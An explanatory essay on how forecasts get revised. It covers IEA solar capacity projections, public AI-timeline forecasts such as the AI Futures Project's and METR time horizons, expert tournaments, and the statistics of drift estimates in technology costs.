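Most restatements of Moore's law made it slower. Solar power forecasts, by contrast, were raised for nearly two decades because the world kept installing more panels than forecasters had expected. The best-known case is the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises governments on energy. Its yearly *World Energy Outlook* projects how much solar capacity the world will build. Capacity is the most power that panels can produce, and one gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts.

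### Projected and actual building

Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, made the pattern famous with a chart of successive editions of the Outlook since 2002. Each edition has a line showing how many gigawatts the agency expected the world to add every year, and another line shows what the world actually added. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, observed that each of the agency's lines begins near the latest actual figure and then stays flat. A year later the agency moved the starting point up to the new actual figure and drew another flat line.

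| Edition or period | What the agency projected | What the world built |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2010 | Growth of 16% to 32% a year | 38% a year on average |
| 2010 edition | About 11 GW a year in 2016–2020 and 17 GW in 2021–2025 | 98 GW a year, then 335 GW |
| Early 2016 | 50 GW a year, levelling off from 2017 and then declining | 82 GW a year in 2016–2017 |
| 2018 edition | Additions declining to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 335 GW a year in 2021–2025 |
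| 2025 edition | 540 to 650 GW a year on average to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |

The growth rates in the first row come from Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, a guest post reprinted by climatechange.ie in which Creutzig summarised research with colleagues on past energy models. The yearly figures for the 2010 edition are calculated from the totals in Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026). Pulse reported the early-2016 projection. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) covered the 2018 edition, and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* the 2025 one.

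The 2010 edition, whose projections have been tested over the longest period, projected that world solar capacity would reach 57 GW in 2015, 110 GW in 2020 and 197 GW in 2025. The actual totals were 222, 710 and 2,383 GW, so the projections were too low by factors of 3.9, 6.5 and 12. Measured in doublings, more than half of the 2025 error (2.0 out of 3.6) had already occurred by 2015. By the end of 2017, world capacity had passed the 294 GW that the agency projected for 2030.

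Actual solar capacity doubled about every three years in both 2015–2020 and 2020–2025. The 2010 edition implied doubling times of 5.3 years for 2015–2020, 5.9 years for 2020–2025 and 8.7 years for 2025–2030. Doubling times lengthen whenever yearly additions grow more slowly than total capacity. The agency later raised its capacity projections but kept this slowdown in them, so it updated each edition for the latest year's additions without considering what they implied about the trend.

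### Why the same error came back

Average solar additions rose from 98 GW a year in 2016–2020 to 335 GW a year in 2021–2025, or about 28% a year. At that rate, a forecast that holds annual additions flat, a reasonable guess for next year in a steady industry, is 22% too low after one year and 71% too low after five. Raising the starting point corrects the old error, but the new forecast will also be too low if it still assumes no growth and additions keep rising.

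Cost estimates were another source of error. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) noted in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most energy-economy models had underestimated how fast renewable technologies would spread and overestimated what they would cost. These two mistakes reinforce each other. A model that selects the cheapest way to supply electricity will build little solar if its estimate of solar's cost is too high. Manufacturers also learn to make panels more cheaply as they make more of them, so a model that builds too little solar will also underestimate how far costs fall.

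Forecasters also had a social reason to be careful. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Gambhir said that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that something will become 80% cheaper in ten years (about 15% a year), even though solar had done just that.

Modellers can write the same caution into a model as a fixed limit. A floor cost is a price below which the model never lets a technology fall, and a growth limit caps how quickly yearly building can increase. Suppose a panel costs $100 and gets 15% cheaper every year, but the model has a floor of $50. The real price drops below the floor in the fifth year and reaches $20 in the tenth. Real floors can exist. Gambhir thought that solar prices might hit some, and a shortage of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, did push prices up in early 2021. But if modellers respond to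 a broken floor by setting a new one just below the latest price, they will soon have to lower it again, because a few years of ordinary progress will take the price below that one too.

Policy was another factor. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*, the 2017 paper behind Creutzig's guest post, concluded that rapid learning and support aimed specifically at solar had both been crucial to its growth. The Outlook's main scenario in those years covered policies governments had already adopted or announced. If governments then add more support each year, such a scenario will be too low each year.

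Dislike of solar can't explain forecasting errors that the agency shared with Greenpeace and the solar industry's own analysts. Critics have suspected the agency of bad motives, and the Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewable energy, accused it of "continuously publishing misleading projections", according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. But Creutzig found that even Greenpeace's projections had been too low. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* listed two more examples from 2019, both from research firms. BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 GW of new solar in 2021, and later raised this to between 160 and 209 GW, so even its new low figure was above its old high one. Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The world added 553 GW in 2024, according to PV Tech's *World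 adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*.

### Conditional scenarios and forecasts

In the agency's defence, the Outlook contains scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario works out what would follow from certain assumptions, here about policy, rather than what the forecaster expects to happen. If governments later do more than the scenario assumed, getting more solar power than it projected doesn't prove it wrong. Such a scenario can even be useful by showing governments where their present policies lead and so prompting them to change those policies.

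The forecasts were conditional on government policies, and growing support for solar mattered a great deal. But it explains only part of the error, because the models' projections of how quickly panels would get cheaper were also wrong. Rerunning an old edition's model with the policies that governments actually adopted would separate the two causes, since any remaining gap between the forecast and the actual outcome would be the model's own error.

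The defence doesn't cover the agency's other publications, such as its medium-term report on renewables, which the agency does call a forecast. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* complained that these forecasts had also fallen seriously short of actual installations, and suggested that they should carry a warning.

A study of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarised, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while the same scenarios' projections for renewables, especially solar, were much too low. Total demand is easier to project because it changes slowly and depends less on subsidies, but the contrast still suggests a specific weakness in projecting technologies that grow fast from a small base.

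Many readers have used the scenarios as forecasts anyway. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) called the Outlook perhaps the world's most respected energy forecast, although the agency's own description refers to "analysis and projections". According to the Carbon Brief post, researchers often use the agency's scenarios to calibrate those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so an underestimate can spread from one set to the other. A scenario like this shows how many panels present policies would produce. Anyone using it to forecast the actual number needs to add a judgement about future policy, and for solar that addition was often larger than the projection itself.

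### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have recently lowered their solar forecasts after raising them many times. This reversal is a harder test of adjusting each new forecast further in the direction of the last revision, a rule that the earlier increases made appealing.

In its October 2025 medium-term report, *Renewables 2025*, the agency cut its forecast for growth in total renewable capacity to 2030 by 248 GW, or 5%, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA: Solar PV To Drive 80% Of Renewables Growth By 2030*. The IEA's *Renewable electricity* attributes more than 70% of the cut to solar, which comes to at least 174 GW. The agency reduced its solar forecast for the United States by almost 40% because tax credits would end sooner and the government had restricted imports and permits. It cut its renewables forecast by 129 GW for China, where the government had replaced fixed electricity prices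 with competitive auctions. It raised its forecasts for India by almost 10% and for the Middle East and North Africa by 23%, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). A forecaster who expected the next revision to go the same way as the last would have predicted increases for some countries and cuts for others.

The headline totals made the cut look much bigger than it was. OE Digital's *IEA Cuts Renewables Growth Outlook to 2030* gave the new total as 4,600 GW and the previous year's as 5,500 GW. Most of the 900 GW difference probably reflects a later starting year, since the new total excludes installations completed before then.

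The next edition, *Renewables 2026*, published in November, forecast 3.6 terawatts (3,600 GW) of new solar in 2026–2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). The 2025 edition had forecast the same total for 2025–2030, but the two totals cover different years and are too rounded to show a cut of a few dozen gigawatts. The agency lowered its forecast of renewable growth in China by almost 116 GW, nearly all of it solar. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) put this cut at 13%, while *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (Joule Post, 2026) put it at 5%. The 5% figure is consistent with the roughly 2,520 GW that the agency expects China to add by 2031.

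The world added 605 GW of solar in 2025 by the agency's count, as pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reported, compared with an October forecast of almost 600 GW. The fall came in 2026, when China's solar additions in the first nine months were almost 55% lower than a year before. The agency now expects the world's additions of all renewables to drop 11% in 2026, to 733 GW.

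BloombergNEF's forecasts for 2026, which Joule Post collected, fell as the year went on:

| Forecast made in | China's solar additions in 2026 (GW) | Rest of the world (GW) | World total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 341 | 308 | 649 |
| August 2026 | about 311 | about 338 | 649 |
| October 2026 | 271 | 313 | 584 |
| November 2026 | 243 | 313 | 556 |

BloombergNEF counted 655 GW of solar power added worldwide in 2025, and the latest forecast is for additions to fall by 15% in 2026. Its analysts called 2026 "the year when the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic" and blamed saturated markets. Where panels produce more midday power than people can use, the price of that power collapses, grid operators switch some panels off, and governments slow down new building. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* also described how developers in China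 rushed to finish projects before the auctions began in mid-2025. Some projects that would otherwise have been built in 2026 were therefore built in 2025.

### Would it have helped to add more?

In early 2016 the IEA projected 50 GW of new solar a year, but the next two years averaged 82 GW. In October 2025 it forecast a little over 500 GW for 2026. Raising that forecast by the same proportion would give about 820 GW.

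Checking that against BloombergNEF's latest estimate requires allowing for different ways of counting. For 2025 alone, the International Renewable Energy Agency counted 510 GW, the IEA 605 GW and BloombergNEF 655 GW. Some of the gap may depend on whether the figure refers to the direct current that panels produce or the alternating current that reaches the grid. The highest count is 28% above the lowest, while BloombergNEF's cuts during 2026 total only 14%. Comparing one organisation's forecast with another's outcome can therefore create an apparent error or hide a real one. Scaled to the IEA's count, BloombergNEF's 556 GW becomes about 514 GW. Without any correction, the IEA's forecast, from a series that critics had mocked for its pessimism, looks nearly right, while BloombergNEF's own forecast from December 2025 looks 17% too high.

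Expecting each revision to go in the same direction as the last would have worked better than always expecting an increase. The agency's last revision for China in 2025 was a cut, and another cut followed in 2026. BloombergNEF lowered its world forecast by 65 GW in October 2026 and by only 28 GW in November. A reader who expected another 65 GW cut would have predicted 519 GW, well below the November figure.

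The rule of adjusting solar forecasts upward did the most harm when revisions turned downward. In mid-2025, after nearly two decades in which most analysts had forecast too little solar power, readers following the rule would have expected even more than analysts forecast. BloombergNEF published its most optimistic outlook for 2030 at that time and has since cut it by more than 200 GW.

A reader who knew why the old forecasts had been too low could have done better. A forecast that additions will stay flat is too low by however much they grow, and too high if they fall. Additions had been growing by about 28% a year but grew by only 12% in 2025, so the correction for 2026 should already have been much smaller. This reasoning would not have predicted China's auctions or their effect, but no one using it would have expected 820 GW.

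The evidence is also against subtracting something from every solar forecast from now on. GlobalData, another research firm, expects additions to recover from 2027, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), and part of the present fall comes from a rush that won't recur every year. The long run of low forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some twenty editions of the Outlook repeated the same few assumptions about the same technology during a single boom. They are much closer to one failed forecast than to twenty, and any statistical test of whether revisions predict errors has to count them that way.

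## Public forecasts of AI progress that were revised again and again

Solar forecasters predicted how much of an existing product the world would build. Many AI forecasters predict when a machine will first be able to do something, such as all the programming at an AI company, and no one can calculate their error until the machine can do it. Some publish a new date every few months and explain the change, so readers can at least check the reasons.

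The fullest record comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027, which the group considered the most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought this was as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later, because it might still take decades but couldn't happen in the past. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. They left the scenario in 2027, partly because it would have been "annoying to change".

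### Dates that moved both ways

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group now defines as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April 2026.

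| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
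| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough. Lifland worked out the 2070 date from a 30% chance that Kokotajlo had once given for 2040. Kokotajlo's 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", while one from 2023 was for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs.

The dates in both series reversed direction twice, getting earlier until the winter of 2024–25 or the following spring, later for the rest of 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, described the first reversal across the whole field, saying that forecast dates got earlier in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then moved later than they had been before those models came out.

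Several newspapers made the 2025 delay look larger than it was. They compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the output of a new model, and some mistook figures based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median date moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. The two forecasters' dates were four years apart that January, so confusing them could create a bigger apparent change than any single revision either of them made that year.

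### New evidence or a new model

The group's revisions also concern several milestones short of AGI:

| Published | Milestone | Change in median | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's time-horizon model: 2027 to 2029 | Corrected model |
| November 2025 | AGI | Lifland: 2033 to 2035 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid-2028; Lifland: early 2032 to mid-2030 | New and remeasured data, lower requirement |
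| August 2026 | Automated coder, if nobody slows AI down | Slightly earlier | New model, new condition |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: end of 2028 to 2027 | New evidence |

A superhuman coder is, roughly, an AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company better than its best engineers. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a model that extrapolated METR's time horizons gave 2027 for this milestone, with an 80% range of 2025 to 2039. The version from a month later gave 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2052. Lifland had already allowed for mistakes in the model, and his personal estimate of 2030 was closer to the revised date than the model's original estimate was.

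AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a new model in December, but that model explains little of Kokotajlo's move to later dates. His median had already reached 2030 in November, when he said that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and his January forecast of December 2030 was only a few months later. Lifland, by contrast, attributed his own move from 2033 to 2035 to the model's early results. The two forecasts moved in the same direction for different reasons, so they don't count as two independent signs of a slowdown.

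The new model also replaced the superhuman coder milestone with a slightly easier one, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland's median for the harder milestone was 2030 in April 2025. Nine months later, the median for the easier one was early 2032, so the delay was larger than the difference between the two dates.

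AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. They cited METR's faster version 1.1 trend, results for new models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and further analysis of older data. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

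A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose the 80% horizon doubles at a steady rate from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, and a working year has 2,000 hours. A horizon of three working years is then 12.3 doublings away, which takes 68 months at the old rate and 49 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens the 49 months to 43. About three quarters of the total 25-month reduction comes from the shorter doubling time, and the rest from Kokotajlo's judgement of what the milestone requires. Kokotajlo's published median moved less than this because the group's model lets later doublings come faster.

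METR's version 1.1 trend was steeper mostly because METR remeasured models from 2023, so some of the evidence for the faster doubling time was also about past progress. The group's summary, that progress had been "faster than we expected over the last 3-5 months", describes only the new models.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying only on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to 20. If uplift minus one grows exponentially, it has to rise from 1 to 19:

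log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.2 doublings.

With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, that would take 21 months and end in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they always exaggerate to the same degree, this would distort the estimated growth rate less than the estimated benefit itself.

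The August update also changed the question to include the assumption that AI development would go as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Anyone who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date, even without learning anything new about AI. Some of the forecasters had already been making this assumption, so it isn't possible to tell exactly how much of that month's small shift came from new evidence and how much from the changed question.

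Kokotajlo became more confident because estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. But one person had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced those choices. Three months later, the group made one of its largest revisions.

### The jump to 2027

On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Individual team members put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

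Their main evidence was METR's assessment, published five days earlier, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, which on a logarithmic scale is a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

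The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. This is a risky way to repair a forecast, because when a model gave a very low probability to something that then happened, the model may be wrong, and the few matching simulations may be a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusions. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates, mostly from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the case for 2027 has some support beyond the filtered simulations. But it relies heavily on METR's estimate. At the lower end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold acceleration, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.2.

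Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thought people had updated too fast. METR had ruled out extra computing power for training as the main cause of the faster progress, but not extra computing power for experiments. According to a model Tadepalli cites, doubling computing power for experiments relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no additional help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power, so productivity and computing power would tend to rise together.

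Tadepalli also questioned the reports of how much AI helps. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported working up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speedup would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI researchers' answers about a similar trade-off imply a speedup of about 1.3 times. And METR's evidence concerned AI research, so it could not show that an AI able to automate that research would soon match experts in every other field. This objection applies much more strongly to the group's AGI forecast than to its forecast for AI researchers.

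*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. AI companies had been reporting the acceleration for months, so Mowshowitz thought many people were only now "fixing their failure to update previously". He thought others were revising their forecasts too much. Both can be true because people started from different forecasts.

The group's assessment of its scenario had also changed during the year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they preferred 75%, and in August 70% to 90%. By November they calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. These figures measure different things, and the February figure depended on how they averaged the predictions. Giving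 every prediction equal weight would have raised it to 75%, the same increase that new data had produced by July.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizons

Time horizons allow quicker checks than dates for AGI. On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Extending METR's version 1.0 trends from that model, Claude Opus 4.5, gives very different forecasts depending on the window:

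| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |

In January, Cotra based the forecast on the long-run trend and adjusted it only slightly upward, because it was unclear whether the faster recent trend would continue. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecasts for software "much too conservative" and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, but Cotra also had more direct evidence, because Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours.

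METR has not settled the matter with a direct measurement, because its older tasks became unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours. But at the 110-day doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, the time horizon would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 95 hours by the end of the year. Even starting from five hours and 36 minutes, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, it would reach 45 hours. The January forecast was therefore probably too low, even at its 80th percentile, while the March guess looks close. Both conclusions assume that the new tasks measure roughly the same thing as the old ones.

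Cotra doubted that the measure would mean much for tasks that long. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a team can split a month-long project into smaller pieces. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up, and further doublings would be less informative about what it can do.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had moved the other way in August 2025, towards slower progress, even though his own figures showed METR's doubling time getting shorter. He had thought a much larger jump was possible that year, and GPT-5 did not provide one. Progress was faster than the old trend but slower than the fastest scenarios, so the same result could reasonably lead one forecaster to choose later dates and another earlier ones. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt's update and gave a median of the end of 2029.

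Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that prediction coming true at about 6%. Some revisions reflect only a forecaster thinking again. In the spring of 2026, for example, a commenter who appears to be Greenblatt replied to the forum version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The commenter first claimed to be between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked the numbers and moved close to Lifland, adding, "My views aren't that stable on reflection".

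### Tournaments and panels

Individual forecasters who publish frequent updates may be unusual, so larger groups are a useful comparison. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

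| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress in all four cases, superforecasters by more. But the four results all depend on progress in language models, so they are closer to one error than to four independent ones. Forecasters who underestimate one fast-moving technology can also overestimate another, as both groups did with green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

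Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much better than the typical individual's, but showed no advantage over extending the trend. The questions somewhat favored the simple rules, because many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Extending a trend also still requires choosing a window of past data, and in Cotra's case that choice made a threefold difference to the forecasts for 2026.

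The institute's newer panel surveys many of the same people repeatedly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, slower than METR's trend since 2019. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

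Asking the same people again also reveals disagreement that a change in the average doesn't show. Over nine months, the average estimate of AI's importance by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, on a scale where electricity ranks 8 and agriculture 9. Yet of the 264 people who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

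These movements are harder to separate in older surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for AGI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023, and leaves open whether the researchers were responding to real progress. Experts on the 2026 panel gave a median of 2050, but that date used a different definition of AGI and was conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it doesn't show that the move toward earlier dates reversed.

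Some of the largest errors were in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, wrote in October that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, in which the median date for such a result was about 2054.

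Todd's own forecasts, made for the panel in August 2025, were higher than most but still too low. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Like Cotra, Todd had often forecast progress about midway between the long-run trend and the faster trend seen since 2024. Todd had also assumed that benchmark scores rise in a straight line, and so expected a rise from 2% to 4% to be followed by only a few more points. After correcting both mistakes in late 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

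Some errors about AI went the other way. Todd found that company leaders had usually been too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took 6 to 18 months. Most forecasters had also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters generally underestimated AI's performance on tests and AI companies' revenue, and it would be a mistake to apply the same correction to every forecast about AI.

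A good record on these questions also does not show whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

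## How far a growth estimate should move by chance alone

Technologies advance unevenly, so an estimated growth rate will change from year to year even if the true rate never does. Before drawing conclusions from a revision, a forecaster needs to know how large a revision chance alone would produce. The size depends mainly on whether the effect of a lucky year lasts.

### The random walk with drift

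The random walk with drift is the simplest model in which luck lasts. Each year, the logarithm of the quantity rises by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus random noise that averages zero:

this year's logarithm = last year's logarithm + drift + noise.

With base-2 logarithms, the drift is the number of doublings per year. A lucky year raises the starting point for every later year, and nothing pulls the series back to its old path.

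The usual estimate of the drift is the average yearly step. The ranges of the six drones in the earlier example rose by 1, 0, 1, 2 and 1 doublings, so the estimate is one doubling a year. The steps add up to the total rise, so their average depends only on the first and last drones. Correcting the range of a drone in the middle would not change the estimate.

Suppose m steps have given an estimate g, and then a new step x arrives. The new average is (mg + x)/(m + 1), which means that

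change in the estimate = (x − g)/(m + 1).

The seventh drone flew 128 km, a step of two doublings. The estimate rises by (2 − 1)/6, or 0.17, and the doubling time falls from 12 months to 10.3.

To judge whether 0.17 is a lot, let s be the standard deviation of the noise, which is roughly the size of a typical yearly surprise. The gap x − g varies partly because the new step is noisy (variance s²) and partly because the old estimate is an average of m noisy steps (variance s²/m). Adding the two variances and dividing by (m + 1)² gives

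typical chance revision = s / √(m(m + 1)).

For the drones, s is about 0.71 and m is 5, so a typical chance revision is 0.13 doublings a year. That could change the doubling time from 12 months to 10.6 or 13.8. The seventh drone changed the estimate by only 1.3 times the typical amount, which is little reason to think drones have started improving faster.

### Two sources of forecast error

A forecast for t years ahead starts from the latest value and adds t times the estimated drift. It can go wrong in two ways. The next t years will bring t new surprises, whose variances add up to s²t. The estimated drift is also wrong by some amount, with variance s²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year. After t years the mistake is t times as large, so its variance is t² times as large. Together,

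variance of the forecast error = s²(t + t²/m).

For a five-year forecast, the length of the record makes a big difference:

| Yearly steps in the record | Future surprises (t) | Error in the trend (t²/m) | Total, in units of s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.3 | 13.3 |

With ten steps of past data, two thirds of the variance comes from future surprises, which no analyst could have removed. With three steps, more than 60% comes from error in the estimated trend. The two sources are equal when a forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. A five-year forecast from AI data that begin in 2023 is closer to the three-step case than to the ten-step case.

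Collecting data more often, such as monthly, would improve the estimate of s but not the estimate of drift, which would still depend only on the first and last values and the time between them.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the formula on the costs of real technologies. They collected records for 66 technologies, many of them chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then used hindcasting, in which they treated a past year as the present, estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 8,212 forecasts, and the main analysis used the 6,391 that were up to 20 years ahead.

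Dividing each forecast error by the technology's own estimated noise made it possible to combine the errors for beer, which got about 3% cheaper a year, with those for hard disks, which got 44% cheaper. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to correlated noise, in which good years tend to follow good years. In their model, each year's step includes a fraction θ of the previous year's surprise. For long forecasts from long records, this correlation multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). A θ of 0.63 gives a factor of 1.9, which makes the forecast intervals 38% wider.

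With that correction, the predicted errors closely matched the actual ones for forecasts 3 to 20 years ahead. Errors in one- and two-year forecasts were still somewhat larger than predicted, but within the range expected by chance. The match is partly due to Farmer and Lafond choosing 0.63 to fit the errors. Their direct estimates from the cost records averaged only about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. But they used a single value for all 20 horizons, and it also gave about the right mix of small and large errors.

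The correction matters most for unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices to forecast that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. If they had treated the yearly surprises as independent, the same formula would have given a chance of about 1%.

The forecaster also has to estimate s, and in a short record the steps can happen to be almost equal, which makes a technology look far more predictable than it is. When errors are measured against the estimated noise instead of the true noise, the expected squared error is twice the formula's value for five steps and infinite for three.

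Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts improved as the estimation window lengthened from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as they should if each technology's growth rate is constant. If growth rates often changed permanently, old data would have made the forecasts worse. Forecasters should therefore prefer long windows by default, though an average over 53 technologies can't rule out a lasting change in any one of them.

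Real forecasts would probably do somewhat worse than these. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their full records showed no clear fall in cost. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out.

### Wright's law

Under Moore's law, in the broad sense these researchers use, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production (the total amount ever made) doubles. If making more of something causes its cost to fall, a forecaster could use Wright's law to predict that a fall in production will slow progress.

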